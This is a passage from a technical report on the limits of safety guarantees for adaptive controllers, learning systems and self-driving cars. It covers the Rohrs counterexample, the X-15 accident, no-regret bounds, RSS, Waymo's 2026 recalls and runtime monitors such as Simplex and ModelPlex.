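The adaptive controller's design accounts only for the left-hand factor, which has one pole. The other factor represents a fast, heavily damped motion that hardly affects slow signals but raises the relative degree from 1 to 3. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller's output is k_r times the command plus k_y times the measured output. The gains start at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, where the loop is stable.

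| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, but k_y drifts until the system is unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | steady error for a long time, then unstable |

The frequency of 16.1 radians per second is where the delay reaches 180°.

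In the simulation with a constant disturbance, we can calculate roughly when instability begins. For a fixed k_y, the loop is stable only if k_y is above about −17. The measured output settles near 3/(1 − 2k_y), and k_y falls at a rate equal to the square of that output, so it takes about 800 seconds to fall from −0.65 to −17. With a disturbance a tenth as large, it would take 100 times as long, or about 22 hours, so an hour-long test would not reveal the instability. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output.

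Filtering the output changed nothing essential, and filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which a sine wave was dangerous. The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. In the journal version, which has the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) were milder, accepting such algorithms where a known stable backup controller or some other safety net can guarantee stability.

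### Åström's explanation

In a commentary printed after the article by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström wrote that he thought the infinite gain did not capture the whole problem, and blamed a lack of information in the command signal. In the simulated machine, the steady output matches a constant command whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. Both the pair k_r = 1.15 and k_y = −0.65 and the dangerous pair k_r = 17.5 and k_y = −17 satisfy this equation. The data fit both pairs equally well, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line from one to the other. The car that learns its grip while applying u = −0.79x has the same problem, because several explanations fit its driving data equally well.

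A signal that varies enough to determine all the adjustable parameters is called persistently exciting. A constant determines only one parameter, and a sine wave determines two. Åström argued that a sine-wave command would prevent the drift if its frequency was low enough and it was strong enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. If the designer can't choose the command, the controller can monitor how informative its signals are. When they aren't informative enough, it can add small test movements or stop adapting, which follows Åström's advice not to fit a model to bad data.

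### What the repairs restore

With persistent excitation, the adaptive system converges exponentially when the model is right, and this exponential convergence lets it tolerate some model error. Rohrs and colleagues warn that the tolerable error may be extremely small and that the excitation has to be at low frequencies. Persistent excitation also requires the machine to keep moving when it might otherwise rest.

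A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a chosen threshold. In the simulation with a constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop k_y at −2.5, far from the dangerous value of −17. This restores stability, but the adaptation no longer removes errors smaller than the threshold, and the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances are.

Projection keeps the gains inside a fixed region that contains the right ones. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) proves that, for linear machines whose states the controller can measure in full, projection keeps every signal bounded from any starting state when the disturbance is bounded. With unmodelled dynamics, the same holds if the product of four numbers is below 1. These are the largest gain allowed, an upper limit on the actuator's strength,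 and two ratios, one for the reference model and one for the unmodelled part. Each ratio is how strongly an input drives that part of the system, divided by how fast its slowest motion dies out. Doubling the allowed gain therefore halves the limit on how strongly an input can drive the unmodelled part, unless that part's slowest motion dies out twice as fast. Earlier proofs for unmodelled dynamics covered only some starting states.

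Matsutani and colleagues also prove that the controller tolerates some delay, but their condition essentially requires the machine to be stable without control, which excludes the lane-keeping car.

These guarantees require some of the prior knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace. To limit k_y to −10 rather than −20, an engineer has to know something about the fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

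Other repairs slow the adaptation or the sampling. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly prove a stability criterion for slow adaptation in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (1985). *Uncertainty in Sampled Systems* (1985) points out that some adaptive controllers work well in practice, even though the models of the machines they control must contain errors. It suggests that suitable filters and slow enough sampling may remove most of the high-frequency uncertainty before it reaches the controller.

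### The X-15 accident

Engineers flew adaptive controllers long before they could prove them stable. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew between 1959 and 1968 and reached 6.7 times the speed of sound. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. The MH-96 raised its gains until the control signals began to oscillate at around half a cycle per second, then lowered them. This let it respond quickly in both thin and thick air without accurate aerodynamic data. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reports that pilots generally rated it as good as or better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft.

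On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments. The nose began to drift to the right, while ground control repeatedly said the flight looked good. At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, killing Adams.

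Dydek and colleagues focus on the controller. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and fell into a spinning dive, and the controller's adaptive gains oscillated. But the simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin or the excessive rocking of the wings earlier in the flight. With a modern adaptive controller that has a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft completed the flight after the same fault. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

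The simulation supports a weaker conclusion. The new controller's equations allow for a loss of effectiveness, so the test used a fault that the design covers. The controller also relies on measurements of the aircraft's angles and rates of rotation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) finds that the real accident involved failures of electrical power, instruments and flight control, which affected the pilot's decisions.

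NASA's later analyses put more weight on the wider system. NASA (2015) explains that the experiment's commercial motor contained a high-voltage part that arced in thin air. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the designers assumed it would be safe everywhere. According to Barshi and colleagues, the causes included management's failure to require environmental testing and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert the pilot. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called off the mission when it saw signs of malfunction.

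Yet they also conclude that the MH-96 caused an oscillation whose loads destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by switching the system off. The accounts therefore agree about the last seconds of the flight but differ on whether a better controller would have been enough. It may not have been, because Adams was already in a spin 36 seconds before the oscillation began.

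The system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was known before the flight. According to NASA, a pencil-and-paper method from the early twentieth century explains the oscillation, and designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

NASA still chose adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket after the accident. It kept a fixed-gain controller and added an adaptive part, which strengthens the response when the error is large and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 a fighter aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories to test the controller. The engineers chose a simple design with direct ties to classical stability margins. This is unusual because gain and phase margins do not apply to nonlinear designs such as adaptive control, as Dydek (2007) notes in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*.

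### A limit on every feedback law

Each failure so far concerns a particular algorithm, so one might hope that a cleverer algorithm could cope with any amount of ignorance. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, proved that this is impossible for the system

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where w is noise that stays within some unknown limit and f is an unknown function. They allow every feedback law, meaning every rule that computes u(t) from the outputs y(0), …, y(t). They measure how steep f can be by

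‖f‖ = the limit, as α → ∞, of the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α).

The α makes this measure ignore jumps and other small-scale detail, so it is the slope of f over long distances. The theorem has two halves:

- If L < 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, there is a feedback law that keeps y and u bounded for every f with ‖f‖ ≤ L, from every starting point.
- If L ≥ 3/2 + √2, then for every feedback law and every starting point, there is some f with ‖f‖ ≤ L for which y is unbounded.

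A fixed linear rule u = −ky can handle only slopes below 1, because f might be either Ly or −Ly. Learning almost triples this limit, to 2.91, but cannot raise it further.

The number comes from a race between learning and growth. Leave out the noise, and let R(t) be the length of the range that the outputs have covered up to time t. Suppose the latest output lies a distance d beyond the earlier range. The nearest point where the controller knows f is then d away, so its estimate of f can be wrong by Ld in either direction. The safest choice is to aim for the centre of the range, because the controller doesn't know on which side the next output will land. The next output can still miss the centre by Ld, and so land beyond the end of the range by Ld − R(t)/2. Since d = R(t) − R(t−1), in the worst case

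R(t+1) = (L + 1/2) R(t) − L R(t−1).

If L = 2 and the first step covers a distance of 1, the outputs can exceed the earlier range by 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375, but the next output must fall inside it. If L = 4, they can exceed it by 1, 3.5, 11.75 and 38.9, and the excess can keep growing forever. The equation allows endless growth exactly when (L + 1/2)² ≥ 4L and L is above 1, which gives L ≥ 3/2 + √2. In the stable case, infinitely many outputs must crowd together within a limited range, so the controller eventually has a known point close to the current output.

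### How far the limit reaches

The theorem covers systems with one state variable that act in discrete steps. The controller can apply inputs of any size, and their effects are known exactly. Real controllers are usually more limited, and the second half of the theorem also applies to any larger class of systems that contains this one. That half is a worst-case result, so a particular system with a slope of 5 may still be easy to control. More knowledge about f also raises the limit. For example, if the designer knows that f(−x) = −f(x), each output reveals two values of f, and the same argument gives a limit of 4.

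Fast sampling also helps. Guo considers a continuous system whose controller measures the state and updates its action every h seconds. If the unknown function has a slope of at most L per second, a stabilising controller exists when Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39, and none exists when Lh is above 7.53. The range in between was unresolved when Guo wrote. Control is harder when the system depends on more of its past outputs. If f depends on the last two, stabilisation already becomes impossible at a slope of about 1.8.

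Feedback can fail to stabilise a system even when only one parameter is unknown. Suppose the system contains a known function that grows like y^b, multiplied by an unknown factor θ. With Gaussian noise, least-squares estimation stabilises the system if b is below 4. If b is 4 or more, every feedback law has a positive probability of letting the output grow faster than exponentially. The estimates of θ still converge to the true value, but the function magnifies the remaining error faster than the error shrinks. Without noise the problem is trivial, because θ can be calculated in one step, as the car's grip was.

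Guo also gives a limit for systems that change. Suppose a system's growth factor switches between two values at random, and the controller can't observe the switches directly. If the two values differ by D and the probability of a switch at each step is p, a stabilising feedback law exists exactly when

D² p(1 − p) < 1.

For D = 3, p has to be below about 0.13 or above 0.87. A system that switches at almost every step is as manageable as one that rarely switches, because both are predictable.

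### Learned adaptation in robots

Many recent robots adapt without any of these update rules. Engineers use domain randomisation to train a neural network with a memory, and then freeze its weights. On the real robot, the network's memory of recent readings replaces the estimator. If the floor is slippery, the readings change, and the network chooses different actions in response.

Xie and Guo's limit applies to such a network too, because the network is a function of past observations. A larger network or a longer memory can't raise the limit. Training helps by supplying knowledge in advance, just as knowing that f(−x) = −f(x) helps. A network trained on a range of floors only has to identify which of them it is on.

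The proofs about learned adaptation mostly cover cases where that range is known. For example, Chen, Hu and Jin prove their bounds by assuming that the real world matches one of the simulators.

The evidence for humanoids such as Atlas is experimental. It shows that trained policies worked for particular robots and floors, but it doesn't establish a range of friction or payload over which a robot will always stay upright.

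## Conditions nobody anticipated

Robust and adaptive controllers both handle unknowns that their designers planned for. The engineers don't know the value of the car's grip, but they know it exists and represent it as b in the equation. An unanticipated condition is a feature of the environment that nobody planned for.

### Three ways an assumption can fail

How much of a proof an engineer can rescue depends on what has gone wrong.

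- A known quantity may leave its assumed range. On ice, the car's grip falls to 0.2, and the proof of stability needs about 0.25.
- A known process may have a part that the model leaves out. The model includes steering, but not the delay before the wheels turn.
- The environment may contain something for which the model has no variable, such as a road crew that has closed the lane.

An out-of-range value is the easiest unanticipated condition to handle because the equations still apply. They show, for example, how much harder a car would have to steer on ice.

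A delay changes the equation itself. If each correction takes effect one step late, the error follows

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.79 x(t−1).

Solutions of the form z^t must satisfy z² − 1.2z + 0.79 = 0. Both roots have size √0.79, or about 0.89, so the car sways but the swings shrink by about 11% per step. With a delay of two steps, the equation becomes z³ − 1.2z² + 0.79 = 0, and the largest roots have size 1.10. The car weaves from side to side about once every 11 steps, and the swings double in size about every seven steps.

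The grip is 1 in both cases, well inside the range from 0.25 to 2.8 that the car tolerates, so an engineer who measured it would find nothing wrong. But that range assumes that steering acts at once. With a two-step delay, the car is stable only if its grip is between 0.25 and 0.72. The delayed car would pass a test on a wet road with b = 0.5, where the swings shrink by 10% per step, and then fail on a dry one. Lower grip helps because it weakens corrections that come too late. The adaptive controllers in Rohrs's counterexample failed for a similar reason, since their proofs assumed the machine had no extra lags.

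No value of x, u or b describes a closed lane. The equation may be perfectly accurate, in which case the car returns to the middle of its lane, as proved, and drives into the roadworks. The proof is still correct, but the requirement to stay in the middle of the lane made sense only while the lane was open.

Missing variables are hard to avoid because designers choose the variables in advance. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) describes a general architecture in which designers build in knowledge that includes a list of all the relevant types of agents and objects. During operation, the system uses learning mainly to estimate parameters and resolve ambiguities. In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Rakow (2023) likewise assumes that designers have already fixed which objects and relations a system's beliefs can represent. Rakow accepts that no world model will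 match reality and leaves robustness against the unknown to later work.

These grades depend on the model as much as on the condition. If the engineers add a variable for the delay, a delay of two steps is just an out-of-range value. Engineers often make this kind of change after an accident, which can make the condition look foreseeable in hindsight. The grades also don't measure danger, since a one-step delay is harmless here and an ordinary patch of ice is dangerous.

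### Can any guarantee cover the unanticipated?

A short argument suggests that no competency guarantee can cover a condition nobody anticipated. A guarantee covers a class of environments that the designers state in advance, and an unanticipated condition lies outside that class.

The argument is valid, but it depends largely on its definition of "unanticipated". In ordinary speech, a condition is unanticipated if nobody thought of it, and an environment nobody thought of can still belong to the stated class. Suppose engineers who have wind in mind prove that sideways pushes of up to 10 cm per step leave the car within about 17 cm of the middle. The proof also covers a passenger knocking the steering wheel or a dog jumping in the back, as long as the push stays within that limit. Similarly, the small-gain theorem covers any stable distortion of the steering below 75%, whatever its cause.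 Designers have to bound the effect of a condition, which they can often do without knowing its cause.

A guarantee of absolute performance can't cover every possible environment. In the "Heaven or Hell" environment, no learner can be sure of choosing well at the first step, and Xie and Guo's theorem rules out stabilising every unknown function, even with only one state variable. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, note that research on computer systems often assumes a closed world, where all possible conditions are known. But a guarantee of only relative performance can drop nearly every assumption about the environment.

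### Guarantees for arbitrary sequences

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10,000 trips and chooses one of ten routes each time. Its loss is 1 if the trip is late and 0 if it is on time. After each trip, cameras in the aisles show which of the other routes would have been late. The robot's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single route in hindsight. We assume nothing about why routes are slow.

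The American statistician James Hannan proved in the 1950s that a learner can keep this kind of regret small. A later method, called Hedge, works as follows:

1. Every route starts with a weight of 1.
2. Before each trip, the robot picks a route at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the trip, the robot multiplies the weight of each route by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that route's loss and η is a small positive number.

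Let L be the robot's expected total loss, L* the total loss of the best route, N the number of routes and T the number of trips. The sum of the weights starts at N. It can never fall below the weight of the best route, which ends at e^(−ηL*). On each trip, the sum shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the robot's expected loss on that trip, so frequent lateness makes the sum fall fast. Putting these facts together gives

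e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. With the best choice of η, the regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

For ten routes and 10,000 trips, the robot is late on at most about 107 more trips, on average, than if it had known the best route from the start. This limit holds even if a pipe bursts, the staff go on strike or wasps nest in an aisle, and the designers don't have to anticipate any of these events.

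The guarantee still assumes that the list of routes is fixed, that losses have a known maximum, and that nobody can predict the robot's random choices. The last assumption matters because a robot that always took the route with the highest weight could be late on every trip if someone who knew the rule blocked that route each time, while one of the ten routes would have been late on at most 1,000 trips. If the robot learns only about the route it took, a similar method still works, but the bound rises to about 680.

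### What no-regret guarantees give up

Low regret doesn't imply good performance. If the best route is late on 90% of trips, a robot that is late on 91% can still meet the guarantee.

The comparison is also only with fixed choices. Suppose there are two routes, one blocked on odd days and the other on even days. Always taking the same route makes a robot late half the time, so a robot that is late half the time has no regret, although it could be on time every day by alternating. Designers can compare the robot with more demanding alternatives, but the guarantee becomes weaker. If the comparison includes every plan that changes route ten times, the bound rises from 107 to about 710 because there are far more plans. If it includes every possible sequence of routes, the bound is about 10,700, which is more than the number of trips.

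The bound is also too loose to rule out rare disasters such as collisions. The designers could count a collision as a loss of 1 and a late trip as a loss of 0.0001, but the bound would then allow the equivalent of 107 more collisions than on the best route. If some route never has a collision, a sharper bound applies, but it still allows about two.

The guarantee weakens most when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose robots meet repeatedly at a narrow door. A robot loses 1 second by waiting and no time by pushing ahead. But if it pushed ahead last time, the other robots push ahead this time, which delays it by 3 seconds. A robot that always waits therefore loses 1 second per meeting, while one that always pushes loses 3. Hedge still learns to push, because at each meeting pushing is 1 second faster than waiting, whatever the others do. Its regret is low because regret is calculated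 with the other robots' behaviour held fixed, which leaves out how they would have behaved if the robot had waited at earlier meetings.

In the extreme case, "Heaven or Hell", a learner that chooses wrongly at the first step receives nothing from then on, whatever it does. Every fixed action then looks equally bad, so the learner's regret in this sense is zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved in 2012 that if the learner's choices can affect the environment indefinitely, no learner can guarantee low regret compared with what a fixed choice would actually have earned. If only the last few choices affect the environment, a learner can guarantee this by keeping to each choice for a while. In most of the tasks in this report, the environment reacts to what the learner does. For example, a car's steering determines where the car is at the next step.

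### Confidence in a wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over a list of hypotheses and updates it as data arrive. The true state of affairs may not be on the list, and the statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens then. Under fairly general conditions, belief concentrates on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth, even if it isn't very close. Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

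D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ),

where p gives the true probabilities and q those of the hypothesis.

Suppose the warehouse robot drops its box on 20% of fast carries, but it considers only two hypotheses, 10% and 40%. The divergence is 0.044 for the first and 0.092 for the second, so the odds in favour of 10% grow by a factor of about e^0.047 per carry. They are 111 to 1 after 100 carries with 20 drops, and about 12,000 to 1 after 200 carries with 40 drops, so more data makes the robot more confident in a wrong rate. If the rate were 10%, carrying boxes fast would be the right choice, so the robot does that, with a total loss of 15.3 instead of the 10 it would incur by going slowly.

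When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, a system's belief may never settle. Suppose gusts come from the left and the right equally often, but a car considers only two hypotheses, that 75% come from the left or that 75% come from the right. After 10,000 gusts, one side will typically have had about 100 more than the other, which gives odds of about 3^100 to 1 for the hypothesis that favors that side. The car is almost certain of one wrong hypothesis for long periods, then almost certain of the other.

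Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest observation, which is the Hedge update with η = 1 and logarithmic loss. It has a similar guarantee. For any sequence of observations, a learner that starts with equal belief in N hypotheses has a total logarithmic loss at most ln N higher than that of the best hypothesis. The robot's predictions satisfy this bound, but the robot still chooses the wrong speed. AIXI avoids the problem in theory by giving weight to every computable environment.

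A learner can sometimes detect that all of its hypotheses are wrong. For example, a robot might drop 20 objects in 100 carries when its model predicted 10. Bayes' rule doesn't detect this mismatch because it only compares the hypotheses with each other, so a separate monitor has to compare the predictions with the results.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Driving is a task where engineers have tried to state the assumptions in full. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules with a proof that a car which follows them will not cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with one car following another in a single lane. The smallest safe gap is

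d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2β_r) − v_f² / (2β_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least β_r, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most β_f.

If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², β_r = 4 m/s² and β_f = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 15.4 m before it starts to brake and 124.0 m while braking. The front car needs 56.3 m to stop, so the safe gap is about 83 m.

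Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within time ρ and brake at β_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. The cars start at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, this response restores a safe gap or stops the rear car, without a collision.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked a version of this proof by computer. Their theorem explicitly requires, among other preconditions, that β_r be smaller than β_f. The original proof also uses this inequality, but only in passing. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that if the rear car has the better brakes, the formula can miss a collision while both cars are still moving, because it compares only where they would come to rest. If the two braking rates in the example are swapped, the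 formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the corrected formula gives about 2.4 m.

Suppose the rear car's brakes have overheated and β_r is really 2 m/s². The safe gap is then about 207 m. If the car keeps the 83 m gap it calculated and the front car brakes hard, it will hit the stopped car at about 22 m/s (80 km/h). Or suppose the brakes are fine but a boulder falls onto the road and stops the front car instantly. The safe gap is then 139 m, and at 83 m the rear car hits the front car at about 21 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed.

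Koopman and colleagues give several examples of events that violate the assumptions, including the boulder, sudden ice, a front car that slides backwards down an icy hill, and a spilled cargo of slime eels. The eels are unforeseen and RSS has no variable for them, but their main effect is a foreseeable loss of friction, and the braking rates in the formula depend on friction. The formula covers only two cars, however, so it has no variable for a much slower third car that is revealed when the car in front swerves.

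*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that RSS also assumes that the system never malfunctions and that its sensors detect all road users perfectly.

### The cost of wider assumptions

Designers can widen the assumptions, but the car then has to keep a much larger distance. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps at 25 m/s for a range of braking rates, from 1.4 m for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes to 727 m for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. If the front car were assumed to be able to stop instantly, the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally, and want regulators to set reasonable values.

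Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, with a separate proof for each. This lets each proof use tight assumptions. The car switches between regions according to its estimate of the conditions, but it may choose the wrong one, and no proof can rule that out.

Another way to cover more situations is to promise less. RSS promises only that a car won't be responsible for a collision, because a car surrounded by other cars can't prevent them from driving into it. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car using the model "will never cause an accident". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that each proof assumes that other drivers behave responsibly, and rules out events such as a comet hitting the car in front. If a comet does hit it, the car behind may crash but is not to blame.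 No-regret guarantees similarly cover very many environments by lowering the standard of success.

Even this lower standard applies only where someone has written a rule. Hasuo notes that engineers prove RSS rules separately for each driving scenario, such as following, merging or crossing, and that the number of scenarios is huge. Where no rule applies, Hasuo suggests relying on the car's ordinary controller on a best-effort basis. A car approaching a closed lane may have a safe gap to the car in front.

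### Waymo's failures in 2026

Waymo's cars don't use Mobileye's software, so their record doesn't test RSS. But the record shows which conditions cause trouble for a widely used driverless car.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that was possibly too deep to cross on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles and limited the conditions in which they could drive until it had a full remedy. In May, Waymo paused its freeway rides because of trouble in construction zones. It also recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

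Waymo changed its software and began restoring freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Sataua, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The resulting pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

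Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily obstructed the officer.

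Someone seems to have anticipated each of these conditions. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The car at the flood had detected the water, so its model could represent the water in some way, and the mistake was in how the car responded. In the case of the officer, it seems more likely that the model lacked something, perhaps the fact that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. These judgments are tentative because the public accounts don't describe Waymo's world model.

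The freeway closures show that engineers can anticipate a condition in general and still miss some of its forms. After May, Waymo's engineers knew about closed freeway lanes, but the fix didn't cover every kind of closure. Something similar may have happened with school buses. The federal road-safety regulator is investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed a fix.

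A car can also end up outside its known limits. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in the rain. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that four vehicles went around it safely in just over two minutes. Then an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A blame-based rule would probably hold the SUV's driver responsible, but the Waymo's stop helped cause the crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety should include an acceptable response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a car out of the conditions it was designed for.

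### Incidents beside the crash record

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, according to ConsumerAffairs. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

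This is strong evidence about the mix of roads where the cars drove, but it gives little information about any one rare condition. Waymo says that the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they don't appear in the crash figures, and the cars could have entered many more closures without changing those figures. The incident reports and recalls prove that a particular weakness exists, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often the cars met a closed lane. California's regulators will keep their restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards.

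Measuring the rate of very rare accidents takes far more miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. A car with that rate has about a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length proves little. Waymo has driven 270 million miles, nine times that distance, which is enough for a rough comparison with human drivers. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to be a thousand times safer than humans, and testing that would take about 30 billion miles, more than 100 times what Waymo has driven.

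They add that any change to the planning software would require starting again, because it might introduce a new fault. This is probably too strict, since most changes leave most of a car's behaviour alone. But the problem is real, and Sataua quotes a similar warning from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Waymo keeps changing its software, so some of the 270 million miles were driven on versions no longer in use. Fixing the problem with closed lanes will change the software again.

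## Detecting during operation that an assumption has failed

Nobody can prove a car safe for every road it might meet, but the car may be able to detect when a road doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. A runtime monitor is a component that checks those assumptions during operation. When one fails, the monitor switches control to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that relies on fewer assumptions.

With a monitor and a fallback, the system can meet its requirement ψ even when an assumption of the original proof fails, as long as the monitor detects the failure soon enough for the fallback to recover and the fallback's own assumptions hold. The guarantee therefore covers more environments. But ψ has to be a requirement the fallback can meet, which usually means safety. A car that has pulled over may be safe, but it won't arrive on time, so a proof of optimal driving no longer applies after the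 switch to the fallback.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, combines an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified with a simple, verified baseline controller. A decision module chooses which of the two drives the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety constraints. An admissible state is recoverable if the baseline controller, starting there, keeps the machine in admissible states forever. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable.

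Suppose the car must stay within 1 m of the middle of its lane, and its steering correction can't exceed 0.5. The baseline rule is u = −0.79x, up to that limit. At b = 1 this rule reduces the error from anywhere within 1 m, so all these states are recoverable. At worst, the advanced controller steers as hard as possible the wrong way, which turns an error of x into 1.2x + 0.5. The car then stays within 1 m only if x is at most 0.42 m. A decision module that checks once per step, without access to the advanced controller's next command, therefore has to switch to the baseline rule at 0.42 m. If it could check only every second step, it could never use the advanced controller, because two wrong commands would take the car from the middle of the lane to 1.1 m away.

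The general rule is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the machine runs between checks. A module that receives the proposed command can be less strict. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a method that predicts the next state under that command and switches only if this state would lie outside the safe region. At x = 0.8, for example, a command of −0.3 leads to 0.66, so it is allowed. The method also makes the car wait before it returns to the advanced controller, because switching rapidly between two controllers can cause instability even when each is stable.

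The system switches in time only if the checks are frequent enough, the measurements are accurate to within a known error, and the designers know the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of that region as the constraint on a safe switching rule.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller in advance. During operation, a decision module checks that a sequence of backup commands would keep the machine safe, and keeps the last sequence that passed in case a later check fails. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still rely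 on a model of how the aircraft move.

### ModelPlex

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks the model itself. Its main example is a water tank whose controller sets a flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second and acts at least once every ε seconds. The paper proves that the water level x never exceeds the tank's maximum m if the controller always keeps f at or below (m − x)/ε.

The obvious thing to monitor is whether x exceeds m, but by then the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the verified model could have produced the change from the last measurement to the current one. To find the conditions for this, a theorem prover tries to show in advance that the model can produce every possible change. The attempt fails, since a real tank can do things that the model can't, and the conditions that remain unproved are the ones to monitor. For the tank they are

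- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_old)/ε
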